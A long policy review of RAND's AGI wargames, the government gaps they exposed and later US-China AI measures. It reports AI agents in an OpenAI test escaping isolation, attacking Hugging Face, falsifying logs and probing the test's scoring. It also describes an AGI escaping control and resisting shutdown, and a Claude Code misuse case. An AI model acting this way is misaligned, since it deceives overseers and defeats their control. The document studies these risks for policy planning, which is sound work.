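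Players thought conventional diplomatic, economic and cyber responses might not be enough against a campaign that moved this fast. Sanctions, for example, could take months to work, while a rumour can draw a crowd the same evening. RAND recommends investing in asymmetric responses, which put pressure on an opponent in a different area from the one it attacked. It also recommends a clear strategy for escalation, and forming partnerships with AI developers and online platforms before a crisis. Platforms could be especially helpful because they can see how accounts behave, which might reveal coordination that isn't visible in any single post.

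The games also suggested that the United States and its allies would respond better if they worked together to identify who was responsible and to act, but they still lack the mechanisms to do so. A joint accusation might be more believable to Americans who distrust their own government. But it would take longer to agree on, and the players were already struggling to decide in time.

### When the crisis reaches a mayor first

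RAND warns that state and local officials may face this kind of campaign before anyone in Washington does. If a crowd gathers outside a data centre, the local police will probably get the first call. The mayor has to decide whether to close roads, and the governor may have to decide whether to send the National Guard, the state's part-time military force.

They might make those decisions without clear communication with federal agencies or enough understanding of the systems involved. A mayor may not know that intelligence officers suspect China of organising the campaign, because that information is secret. She also may not know whether the data centre is training a chatbot or running the software that local hospitals use. Police who mistake a foreign operation for a normal protest may be unprepared for an attack. The opposite mistake could lead them to injure people exercising their rights,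 which would give the campaign better material.

RAND recommends improving coordination between federal and state governments and naming a clear leader for campaigns that cross jurisdictions. But it does not list state or local officials among the players, so the warning comes mainly from people considering the problem from the president's point of view. Governors and police chiefs might describe different gaps. For instance, they might care less about who leads than about how quickly Washington can tell them what they are dealing with.

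Molander and colleagues concluded in the 1990s that strategic information warfare has no "front line". Their players had to worry about attacks on infrastructure such as electricity and air traffic control. In Societal Warfare the same applies to politics, since a town's dispute over a data centre can become part of a conflict between two nuclear powers.

### Economic Crisis and Business and Civil Society

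In Societal Warfare, China draws much of the material it uses to fuel unrest from job losses, which are also a central problem in two other scenarios, Economic Crisis and Business and Civil Society. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* combines the findings of 26 games of those two scenarios, played between April 2025 and May 2026.

The players came from the United States, Europe and Asia. Some had served in government or led businesses and civil-society groups, and others were specialists in AI policy or worked at think tanks. In the Business and Civil Society scenario, they played business and civil-society leaders, according to Society Speaks' *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Business and Civil Society Scenario* (2026).

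In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace entire categories of workers much faster than existing programmes could respond. Those programmes assume that most people who lose a job can find another. American unemployment insurance usually pays for no more than about six months, which is often long enough to find a new job unless the whole occupation has disappeared. Retraining accountants as programmers is little use if the same AI can do both jobs, and AI may improve before they can finish the course.

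RAND recommends monitoring the labour market in real time and authorising emergency spending in advance, so that payments begin when job losses cross a threshold, without a long debate in Congress during the crisis. Lawmakers would still have to choose the threshold. If it counted only jobs lost because of AI, officials would have to prove the cause of each loss, and employers might describe ordinary layoffs in whatever way suited them. A threshold based on total unemployment would be simpler. It might sometimes trigger payments in an ordinary recession, but unemployed people would need help then too.

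### A tax system that depends on wages

The US government collects much of its revenue from people's earnings. If companies use AI to produce more with fewer workers, income tax revenue can fall while the need for public spending rises, even as the country as a whole gets richer.

The following example uses invented numbers. A country has 100 workers, who each earn 6 units of money a year, and company owners receive the rest of what the country produces as profit. The government taxes wages at 30 per cent and profits at 10 per cent, and its budget is balanced. AI then raises production by 10 per cent, but 20 workers lose their jobs, and the government pays each of them 2 units a year.

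| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total production | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Wages | 600 | 480 |
| Profits | 400 | 620 |
| Tax on wages (30%) | 180 | 144 |
| Tax on profits (10%) | 40 | 62 |
| **Total revenue** | **220** | **206** |
| **Public spending** | **220** | **260** |
| **Deficit** | **0** | **54** |

The country produces 100 units more than before, but the government collects 14 units less and has to spend 40 more. Income has moved from wages to profits, which the government taxes at a third of the rate on wages.

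Growth alone would not easily fix this. If 20 workers remained unemployed and tax rates stayed the same, production would have to rise 64 per cent, to 1,640 units, for revenue to cover spending. The government could instead raise the tax on profits from 10 to about 19 per cent. But if companies responded by moving a quarter of their profits abroad, the rate would have to be about 25 per cent, which might drive out more profits. RAND therefore recommends international coordination on AI taxation and trade, to discourage companies from moving money to whichever country taxes or regulates them least.

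The deficit of 54 depends on the assumptions. It would be 22 if half the displaced workers quickly found new jobs at their old pay and production stayed at 1,100. If the government already taxed wages and profits at the same rate, revenue would rise with production, although spending might still rise faster. People who expect AI to create many new jobs, or whose countries rely less on taxing wages, therefore have reason to worry less about the tax problem.

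### Companies that governments depend on

Players repeatedly worried that a few companies controlling the most powerful AI could resist oversight, gain control of political processes and concentrate wealth in ways that destabilise democracy.

The tax problem could make this worse. In the invented example, the tax on profits provides 18 per cent of government revenue before AI, and 45 per cent if the government raises the tax to close the deficit. If most of the new profits belong to a handful of AI companies, the government would depend on them for money as well as technology, and ministers may hesitate to impose rules that could reduce those profits or lead the companies to leave.

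Players in other scenarios would have added to that dependence on AI companies. In Robot Insurgency, some wanted to ask the companies to analyse the agents at short notice. Each request makes sense in an emergency, but together they would make it harder for officials to say no to the companies later.

RAND recommends that the government develop its own ability to evaluate the most advanced AI, so that it doesn't have to rely on AI laboratories' reports about themselves. It also recommends playbooks for dealing with dominant AI companies, ranging from information-sharing to emergency intervention. An intervention would be far more credible if the government had people who could run, or at least understand, the systems it was taking over. Those people are scarce and expensive, and AI companies compete to hire them.

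Competition with China makes job losses harder to manage. The United States may lose jobs faster than it can help the people who held them if it adopts AI quickly to keep up, but it may lose economic and political ground if it slows down. Players found no easy answer. Societal Warfare adds a reason to think that unrest at home could also weaken the country abroad, because China could exploit the anger that rapid job losses cause. Even if the United States led in AI, attacks on data centres by its own citizens would leave it less secure.

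### What players outside the Principals Committee wanted

The 26 economic games involved business and civil-society leaders as well as former officials, and RAND combines their findings. These games can therefore be compared only as a whole with those in which players advised the president. Players in the two sets of games made quite different requests.

| Subject | Games about advising the president | Economic Crisis and Business and Civil Society |
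|---|---|---|
| **AI companies** | Investment, looser energy rules, access to government data and a framework for cooperation | Independent evaluation of AI, and plans that go as far as emergency intervention |
| **Early warning** | Who carried out an attack, or whether a disease is spreading | How quickly people are losing their jobs |
| **Emergency measures** | Shutdowns, cyber operations and military options | Spending that lawmakers have approved in advance |
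| **The public** | Messages to prevent panic, and advice on self-protection | New ways for people to earn a living and contribute |
| **Other countries** | Deterrence, and a back channel with China | Coordination on taxes and trade |

Players in Two Moonshots often saw an AI company as a partner that the government should help to move faster, while players in the economic games were more likely to see such a company as a potential rival to the government. Both views could be right at different times. A government that gave a company money, electricity and secret data during a race with China might find the company much harder to control afterwards. The government could attach conditions at the start, while the company still needed its help.

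They also differed about what to do for ordinary people. RAND's economic report recommends testing shorter working weeks, universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), national service and more jobs in caring for others before a crisis makes careful discussion impossible. A trial of basic income in a town with plenty of jobs can show whether people work less when they have the money, but not how they would live if there were few jobs to find. Basic income would also be expensive. In the invented country, paying each of the 100 workers 2 units would cost 200 units, nearly all the revenue the government collects after AI arrives.

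Players in both sets of games called for independent checks on AI companies' claims. In Two Moonshots, the government needed to know whether a company had built AGI. In the economic games, players worried that a government relying on companies' own reports could not oversee them. Players made the same request from different starting points, so it probably doesn't depend on one scenario or profession.

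The differences are harder to interpret because the two sets of players also faced different crises. A secretary of defence shown unemployment figures might ask for basic income, and a union leader shown a cyberattack might ask for the army. RAND could test this by giving Economic Crisis to a group of officials only and to another of employers and union leaders. If both groups wanted the same things, the crisis would explain the differences better than the players' backgrounds do.

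## The options officials lacked, and which of them exist now

Players in RAND's games often agreed on much of what they wanted to do, then found that the government had no ready way to do it. Smith and colleagues report this most bluntly for Robot Insurgency, where many players thought current capabilities "would be insufficient". These players called the government's ability to shut down cyber-physical systems "poor" and indicated that the United States "had not done the thinking or built the capabilities" for a plan to find and stop infected machines.

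Most of the people who made these judgments were analysts rather than officials. Of the 50 players across the four runs, seven were current or former principals (the most senior level of official), ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. But all 11 players in the fourth run were current or former officials, and they raised the same main problems as the other groups, so the analysts were not the only ones who thought the government unprepared.

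The serving officials came from the departments of War (formerly Defense), State, the Treasury and Commerce, and from the intelligence community. Smith and colleagues do not list the Department of Homeland Security among them, although players fell back on its list of infrastructure sectors. Some of the missing plans may therefore exist in an office that no player knew well. They would still be of limited use in a crisis if the president's advisers had never heard of them.

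### Information, authority, means and plans

RAND sorts what players wanted into key issues, capabilities and playbooks, which correspond roughly to missing information, technical means and plans. Players also faced problems of legal authority, which RAND's three research questions do not cover. In Two Moonshots, players who wanted an aggressive response would have had to bypass normal government processes, and those in Robot Insurgency asked for rules of engagement.

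Suppose that the president wants to stop one model of delivery robot that hostile agents have taken over. Officials would need:

- **Information** about which robots run the infected software, where they are and who operates them
- **Legal authority** to order a private company to stop its machines
- **Technical means**, such as a switch that still works when an agent controls the robot's software
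- **A plan** that specifies who calls the manufacturer, which hospitals may keep their robots running, and when the rest can restart.

Officials could improvise without a plan, though slowly, but even a good plan could not stop the robots without a working switch. The remedies also differ in how much work and time they take. A few people in one office can write a plan in months, while giving officials a new power may take an act of Congress, and a switch may require every manufacturer to redesign its product.

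The table sorts the gaps that recurred across RAND's scenarios into these four categories. RAND does not classify the gaps this way, so the right-hand column is an interpretation of what players asked for.

| Gap | Scenarios in which it came up | What was mainly missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent assessment of frontier models** | Two Moonshots, Cyber Surprise, Robot Insurgency, the economic games | Information, technical means |
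| **Fast attribution** | Cyber Surprise, Robot Insurgency, Societal Warfare | Information, technical means |
| **Targeted shutdown of systems** | Robot Insurgency | All four |
| **Working arrangements with AI companies** | Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency, Viral Uplift, Societal Warfare, the economic games | Legal authority, plans |
| **A channel to Beijing** | Robot Insurgency | Plans |
| **Backup infrastructure** | Robot Insurgency, and Cyber Surprise as plans to protect infrastructure | Technical means, plans |
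| **Emergency economic tools** | Cyber Surprise, Robot Insurgency, the economic games | Legal authority, plans |

The need for working arrangements with AI companies came up in the widest range of crises, from pandemics to unemployment, probably because the companies own the technology and employ most of the people who understand it. The need for targeted shutdown and a channel to Beijing came up in only one scenario, although all four groups that played it wanted both. Some players in Two Moonshots also favoured an understanding with China, which would need a channel of some kind.

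European officials found several of the same gaps. In three exercises Shamir and colleagues ran, 15 to 20 senior officials per country played cabinet members. They had no trustworthy, independent way to assess the fictional FlowGPT model, so they depended on its developer's account of the risks. The government in the scenario had also funded and publicly backed that developer, so acting against it meant admitting a failure of governance and acting against an asset the country had paid for. An American president who gave the company in Two Moonshots the support it asked for could end up in the same position.

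The second turn of the European exercise introduced a rival model that was as capable as FlowGPT but had few safety constraints. It was open-weight, so anyone could download and run it. The government's influence over FlowGPT's developer then helped little, because criminals could use the rival model instead. Arrangements with leading companies therefore work only while those companies control the most capable systems.

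### RAND's case for planning now

In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, a Foreign Affairs essay, RAND's Matan Chorev and Joel Predd argue for contingency plans partly by recalling three US administrations whose strategies events overturned. George W. Bush planned to reduce America's global commitments until the attacks of September 11. Barack Obama was trying to leave the Middle East when revolutions broke out across the Arab world. The Biden administration wanted stable relations with Moscow so it could concentrate on China, but then Russia invaded Ukraine.

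Chorev and Predd argue that policymakers could foresee many of the trends behind these events but mostly failed to plan for their most difficult consequences and had to rebuild their strategies during the crisis. They expect AI to be even more disruptive.

The three examples show that being unprepared is harmful. They are weaker evidence that plans would have helped, because a plan written in the summer of 2001 might have prepared for a different attack. But even an imperfect plan can produce something useful, such as a list of people to call or a law that already permits an emergency measure.

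In March 2025, Mitre asked a Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a leading AI company announced a model equivalent to a million computer programmers, each as capable as the top 1 per cent of human programmers. He recommended that officials learn what the technology can do, since private companies rather than the government are developing it, and that military personnel experiment with it on suitable networks with enough computing power. He then turned to contingency plans for events such as a loss of control or a Chinese breakthrough.

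The order makes sense, because it is hard to plan a response to a dangerous model without knowing what such models do. In a separate interview with RAND, Mitre worried that if AGI arrived, "the U.S. government is not well prepared to handle it". He blamed this on technologists who sound the alarm often knowing too little about national security, and on many national security specialists not knowing where the technology might be going.

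### Plans for a technology nobody has defined

A critic could argue that nobody can write a useful plan for AGI while people disagree about what it is. Every contingency plan needs a trigger. If one official believes that a company reached AGI last month and another believes it is ten years away, they won't agree on whether to act on a plan that starts "when AGI arrives." The European officials had a milder version of this problem. They had no agreed threshold for when an AI incident becomes a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding.

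Planners can avoid much of this problem by tying plans to events. For example, the trigger "AI agents are inside a power company's network and the operator cannot remove them" requires no definition of AGI. Most of what RAND's players wanted could be tied to a trigger of this kind. The Two Moonshots exercise is harder because the event is a company's claim to have reached AGI, but an agreed set of tests could serve as the trigger.

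Plans can also make a crisis more likely. A Manhattan Project-style effort to build AGI might spur China to race, which would aggravate global instability, though Mitre concedes in the interview that it "makes perfect sense" for someone concerned only with keeping America's lead. A moratorium on development would reduce the risk of a rogue AI but might let China or another country get ahead. Mitre concludes that a sensible strategy should not concentrate on one danger at the expense of the others.

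A contingency plan could have some of these effects even before it was carried out. If the government planned to give AI companies money, electricity and classified data as soon as China appeared to be pulling ahead, the companies would have a reason to argue that it was. Chinese officials who learned of the plan might see it as a decision to race.

This objection is strong against plans to accelerate AI, but much weaker against filling most of the gaps in the table. Backup systems for American hospitals give China no reason to hurry, and a crisis channel requires China's participation. Even a plan to accelerate could do some good if it included safety conditions that officials would be tempted to drop in an emergency. The case for planning is therefore stronger when the aim is to limit damage than when it is to win.

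### Nine days to trace an attack

In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The intrusion raised several of the questions that Robot Insurgency players had faced a year earlier, although nobody died and no factories fell under hostile control. The dates below come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and a separate investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

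- **11–13 July:** The agents attack Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses the intrusion.
- **20 July:** OpenAI finds that a swarm of its own agents was probably responsible, and moves to contain them.
- **26 August:** METR publishes its account of how the agents behaved and why.

Finding the probable culprit therefore took nine days from the start of the attack, or seven from its end. That is very close to the week between turns in Robot Insurgency. A president who thought China was responsible would have had to decide during those nine days whether to act on that belief.

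METR found that OpenAI had been testing the cyber abilities of about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, they also falsified logs to try to hide their activity, so investigators could not trust every record.

Players in Robot Insurgency had wanted to know who owned the agents, whether the attack was an accident and what the agents were trying to achieve. OpenAI answered the question of ownership within nine days, but only on the 46th day did METR judge that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring system worked. If the same agents had been attacking a water system, officials would have needed to know this weeks sooner, because ending the test might have removed the reason for the attack.

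The victim disclosed the intrusion, and the company that built the agents traced it. The government's public response came later and was mostly an inquiry into what had happened. Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) that Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in September, about two months after the attack.

The incident shows that people can trace an attack by AI agents fairly quickly under good conditions. OpenAI had run the test, so it could examine its own records, and it was willing to admit responsibility. A foreign government, a criminal group or a less candid company might not have been willing to do so.

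The legal and policy journal Just Security describes a similar earlier case. In November 2025, Anthropic concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated the company's Claude Code tool into attacking about 30 targets around the world. The group had automated 80 to 90 per cent of the operation. Anthropic could examine how the attackers used the tool because it was its own product.

This suggests that attribution is easiest when the attacker uses an American company's model and the company cooperates. Attribution would likely be much harder in Cyber Surprise, in which a Chinese attacker could use a Chinese model, because no American developer would have a record of what the model did. The government would have to rely on traditional intelligence, which it is losing in that scenario.

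On 21 July, the day after OpenAI traced the attack, the Center for Strategic and International Studies ran a tabletop exercise on an AI-enabled cyber crisis with members of two House committees, which it describes in *Red Kraken*. The legislators played the US government, while an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese government. Exercises for legislators are useful because some of the missing options need new laws, and members who have experienced the lack of a legal power, even in a game, may be quicker to vote for it.

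### Getting access to models and testing them

Mitre had urged the government to give its cyber specialists the best available models. By April 2026 the government had made this harder. According to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026), the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The White House was working on a way around that decision, partly so that more of the government could use Mythos Preview, Anthropic's advanced new model. The government was then trying to prepare for a wave of AI-driven cyberattacks after the release of that model and one from OpenAI.

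RAND's players mostly imagined that the government would lack access because companies had not shared their most capable systems. In this case, the model existed and parts of the government wanted it, but another official decision blocked access. Because the obstacle was a matter of authority, the government could remove it without new technology.

An agency that uses Mythos to find flaws in its own software will learn something about the model's abilities, but it may not learn how the model behaves when nothing suggests it is being monitored. That requires independent assessment, with dedicated staff and experiments. IFP, an American think tank, wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models, at least $84 million a year, and wants the centre to be able to advise senior officials directly. In a crisis like the one in Two Moonshots,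 the president would then have a source of technical judgment besides the company asking for help.

In September, six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). An auditor could catch a false claim that a company's staff had missed or wanted to believe. But the accord is voluntary, and an audit of a company's controls does not give officials their own means of testing a model during an emergency.

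In October Trump also put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new federal "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). Having one person in charge could save time when several departments think they are responsible for a crisis, or when each thinks another is. An intelligence chief is well placed to assess a Chinese AGI programme or trace an attack. But helping unemployed workers or keeping hospitals open would fall much more to other departments, so Clayton's usefulness in those crises would depend on his authority over those departments.

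### Working with companies before a crisis

At the 2025 hearing where Mitre testified, Senator Mike Rounds argued that the Defense Department needed capable partners outside the Pentagon who were "moving at breakneck speed" (The Washington Times, 2025). The Army tried one form of partnership in April 2026, when it brought executives from 14 technology companies together with US Cyber Command for a wargame set in 2027. In the scenario, according to Breaking Defense, an adversary used AI to launch repeated attacks that adapted to the Army's defences, possibly faster than people could respond.

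The Army planned to begin fielding and testing AI agents afterwards. An official told reporters that the Army could adapt what industry already had instead of starting from scratch. The US cyber strategy that Just Security discusses includes a similar pledge to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" to defend networks and disrupt opponents.

These are steps towards the AI-enabled cyber defence that Robot Insurgency players wanted, but buying the tools does not settle how much an agent may do without human approval. One participant in the Army's exercise suggested that the military might accept more risk in wartime than in peacetime. Letting an agent repair an Army network without asking may be acceptable during a war, but letting one disconnect a civilian telephone network to stop an attack needs a much clearer rule, which should be written before the attack starts.

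Players in Two Moonshots and the economic games wanted companies to tell the government what their systems could do and when something had gone wrong. IFP recommends that Congress pass an incident-reporting law that protects whistleblowers. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack shows why such a law might matter. The public learned a great deal because the company published a report, but companies with more to hide are less likely to report voluntarily.

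### The line to Beijing

Players in Robot Insurgency wanted officials to have set up and used a back channel to China about rogue AI before they needed it. On 25 September 2026, after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a separate "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' statements. They agree closely, except that the American statement refers throughout to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese one uses the ordinary term. Both governments expected the next exchange by the end of November.

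This is the clearest match between something players lacked and something governments later agreed to create. But the agreement is only a first step. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out that the White House had not said when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share.

On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported a speech in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the dialogue as established but said the two countries were still setting up the channel. He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due that month. Officials had not said publicly who would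 staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. In mid-November, the channel was therefore still incomplete, and the promised exchange had not yet taken place.

Specialists who spoke to VOA suggested what those parts might be. Put together, their proposals would work roughly like this:

1. A company discovers a serious incident and reports it to its own government, because the law requires it to.
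2. The government checks whether the incident passes a threshold that both countries have agreed.
3. If it does, technical staff in one country notify their counterparts in the other.
4. If the incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, the message quickly reaches both leaders.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic reporting systems. Otherwise, Washington could have a good line to Beijing but no information to send because a company had kept quiet.

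Choosing a threshold is also difficult. Triolo thought one likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face intrusion would apparently meet Triolo's test, but probably not Chan's.

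A low threshold for using the channel would give officials practice, which is what RAND's players wanted. But a rival would learn something from every message about what American models can do and where American networks are weak. Triolo warned that whether the channel lasted would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information. A high threshold would reveal less, but officials might then use the channel for the first time during a severe crisis.

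The channel would also help with some of the players' problems more than others. If American investigators knew that a rogue agent was spreading, they could quickly warn Beijing and propose a joint response. If they still suspected China, Beijing could deny responsibility over the phone but couldn't prove its denial that way. The channel would also connect only the United States and China. VOA notes that Australia later accused an OpenAI agent of breaching a government health data portal, and Washington and Canberra would have to handle an incident like that by other means.

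Neither government seems to have wanted a much larger agreement. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi emphasised keeping the technology under human control. VOA also reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. If he is right, the most useful next step would be to staff and test the channel, which would not require a broader agreement about the AI race.

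### Shutdowns, backups and emergency money

The accord, the new federal post and the channel to Beijing do not give officials a way to shut down particular robots or power station controllers. OpenAI faced an easier problem in responding to the Hugging Face attack, because the agents and the test were its own. In Robot Insurgency, the agents had spread to machines that belonged to thousands of other people. Stopping those agents would still require the inventory, legal power, switches and plan that players found they lacked.

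Defenders have made more progress on finding weaknesses than on building backups for systems that might fail. The most advanced models can now find serious flaws in widely used software, and CSIS has urged companies across industries to patch them quickly. Patching makes a successful attack less likely, but it does not give a bank a second payment system when the first one stops, or let a hospital read its patients' records while its main computers are down.

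Backups matter especially because modern systems depend heavily on one another. A RAND paper on advanced AI opens with a remark by the sociologist Charles Perrow about what happens when people add "complexity and coupling to catastrophe". Coupling here means that a failure in one part quickly causes failures in others. An attack that cuts electricity could stop the water pumps, and the lack of water could then close a hospital. A generator at the pumping station would keep the water running and the hospital open.

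Emergency economic tools face a different obstacle. After its economic games, RAND recommended automatic payments to displaced workers, which would need a decision by Congress but no new technology or agreement about what AGI is. The economic measures at the September summit concerned ordinary trade. InfoCom reports that the two sides backed better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction.

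## The five national security problems RAND identified

The Senate testimony in which Mitre imagined a million AI programmers also set out five problems that AGI could pose for national security. He and Predd had published the list a month earlier, in February 2025:

- **Wonder weapons:** AGI gives its first owner a sudden and decisive military advantage.
- **Systemic shifts:** AGI changes what makes countries powerful, and some countries adapt better than others.
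- **Empowered nonexperts:** AGI helps people without specialist training to make weapons of mass destruction.
- **Artificial entities:** AGI acts on its own in the world, beyond human control.
- **Instability:** The race to build AGI leads to a conflict that would not otherwise have happened.

Mitre and Predd's main claim is that governments can't deal with these problems one at a time, because progress on one may make another worse.

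### How each problem would arise

Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is an AI that exploits flaws in an enemy's networks so well that the enemy can't launch a cyberattack in return. He calls this a "splendid first cyber strike", adapting a term from nuclear strategy for an attack that destroys all of an opponent's nuclear weapons before it can fire them. Fear of retaliation discourages many attacks, and this AI would remove much of that fear. Other wonder weapons might not look like weapons. In a June 2025 talk, Mitre suggested a tool that accurately predicts how complex situations will turn out. A government might use it to learn, for instance, which threats its opponent would give in to. He added that no such tools existed yet.

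Systemic shifts would be slower. Mitre mentions the contest between hiders and finders. Submarines are safe mainly because the ocean is hard to search. If AGI could locate them by combining readings from thousands of sensors, a country that relied on submarines would become weaker, even if its rivals built no new weapons. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) studied this contest at RAND along with three others: quantity against quality, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. They suggest that the US military might have to change important parts of its operations to benefit from AI. An air force with a few excellent aircraft might instead need thousands of cheap drones, which would require different factories and training.

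Nonexperts could use AGI as what Mitre calls a "malicious mentor". Unlike a manual, a mentor can explain each step of making a weapon, spot what the user has misunderstood, and help when something fails. Mitre acknowledges that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is different from building one, but he thinks the practical barriers are falling too, and AI agents might carry out some of the tasks themselves.

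Mitre illustrates the problem of artificial entities with an AGI that has advanced programming skills, escapes its developer's control, and operates across cyberspace. Even if it isn't hostile, an AGI whose objective differs from what its designers intended has a reason to resist shutdown, because it can't achieve that objective once it's turned off.

Instability comes from the race to build AGI. A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage may attack before that happens. Mitre warns that beliefs about whether AGI is feasible and how much its first owner would gain could matter as much as the technology. This problem could therefore arise even if nobody built AGI.

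### Where the list came from

Mitre told the senators that RAND's "work has revealed" the five problems. His testimony doesn't mention games or workshops, or credit the list to any particular study. In describing the problems, he cites two outside works. He uses a book by the political scientist Michael Horowitz to support the claim that adopting a new technology matters more than inventing it, and he cites testimony by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio about loss of control.

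Most of the exercises whose results RAND has published began too late to have produced the list. The Robot Insurgency runs began in spring 2025, the economic games in April and the Societal Warfare games in June, all after the paper appeared. The team may have held earlier sessions, since the 52 runs Girven counted took place over the year to October 2025. Those sessions could have influenced Mitre and Predd, but nothing in the testimony suggests that they did.

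The list may instead have influenced the scenarios. Predd helped write both the paper and the reports on Two Moonshots and Robot Insurgency. If he and his colleagues built scenarios around problems they had already identified, it isn't surprising that players ran into those problems.

In his interview with RAND, Mitre said the aim was to give technologists and national security specialists a common starting point. The testimony doesn't identify the most likely problem, so officials can use the list to check whether a strategy has overlooked something, but not to decide where to spend the most money.

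### Which scenarios test which problems

Some scenarios fit the list much better than others. The matches below are an interpretation, not RAND's own classification.

| Problem | Closest scenario | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| **Wonder weapons** | Cyber Surprise | Partly: LING MAO repairs Chinese networks, but players don't know whether it could disarm the United States |
| **Systemic shifts** | None, though Two Moonshots and the economic games touch on it | Poorly: the changes would take years |
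| **Empowered nonexperts** | Viral Uplift | Partly: the virus escapes by accident, and states as well as other groups want similar weapons |
| **Artificial entities** | Robot Insurgency | Closely: agents that nobody controls spread around the world |
| **Instability** | Two Moonshots, Cyber Surprise | Partly: players feel pressure to act first, but the scenario fixes what China does |

Systemic shifts are the hardest of the five problems to fit into a Day After exercise, because the exercise needs an emergency. If an army falls slightly further behind its rival every year, no single event prompts the National Security Advisor to call a meeting.

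The scenarios also raise two problems that the list omits: mass job loss and the power of AI companies. Mitre's examples of systemic shifts are military, while players in the economic games treated unemployment as a crisis in itself. Job loss could still count as a systemic shift, since a country with millions of angry unemployed people would probably be weaker abroad, but an official who used the list as a checklist might not notice unemployment until it had affected the army.

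Mitre and Predd later acknowledged part of this gap. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents papers that RAND commissioned with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. In the introduction, Mitre, Predd and their fellow editors note that AGI could profoundly affect economic and institutional stability without leading to conflict between states.

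Corporate power is harder to fit into RAND's list, because all five problems could be threats from a foreign rival, a terrorist or a machine, and an American company that resists oversight is none of these. James Fearon, a political scientist who wrote one of the papers, observes that if AGI gave its owner almost unlimited power, no system of accountability would be secure enough for people to trust even their own leaders with it. He cites research on "AI-enabled coups", in which the head of an AI project, a head of state or a military official builds an AI workforce that is loyal only to them. Winning the race would make this danger worse, so a strategy that did well against all five problems could still leave Americans under the control of whoever had won.

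Fearon also thinks the danger from nonexperts goes beyond weapons that cause physical harm. He expects AGI to help individuals and small groups run influence campaigns that spread distrust and make it harder for a society to act together, including on AI. The Societal Warfare scenario is similar, except that the Chinese state runs the campaign.

### What a Manhattan Project would do to the five problems

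Following one policy through the whole list shows the tradeoffs. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025). The programme would be most useful against wonder weapons because, if such a weapon is possible, the United States would have a better chance of getting it before China does.

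A centralized project could also help keep dangerous models away from nonexperts. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing their models without government help. A guarded national laboratory could provide that help, and it would not need to sell access to the public. But it would not restrict access to capable models that anyone can already download.

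The effect on systemic shifts is less certain. A secret laboratory could build an advanced system that the rest of the government isn't allowed to see or practise with. The armed forces might then fall behind in using AGI even if their government was the first to invent it.

The programme's effect on the problem of artificial entities depends largely on how it changes competition. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the Perry World House papers, argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allow weaker safeguards if other developers weaken theirs. Outside testers now often get days or weeks with a new model, whereas companies sometimes used to hold models back for many months. A single national project would remove the competition among American companies, but the project's managers could face just as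 much pressure from the race against China.

Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the dangers of powerful technologies, calls the contest to build AGI a "suicide race". He argues that an AI better than people at general reasoning would also be better at AI research, so it could improve and copy itself very quickly, and that nobody has a reliable way to control such a system. If he is right, the winner would not gain a weapon, because the AGI would not obey its owner. But if developers can control AGI, abandoning the effort to build it could give China a real advantage.

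Instability would probably get worse, because China would infer from a crash programme that the United States considered AGI decisive. But reaching AGI quickly could also be safer. Sarah Kreps, whose paper appears beside Brundage's, believes the long period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, when governments can't tell what their rivals have. She compares it to 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AGI might later help leaders predict how a rival would interpret their actions.

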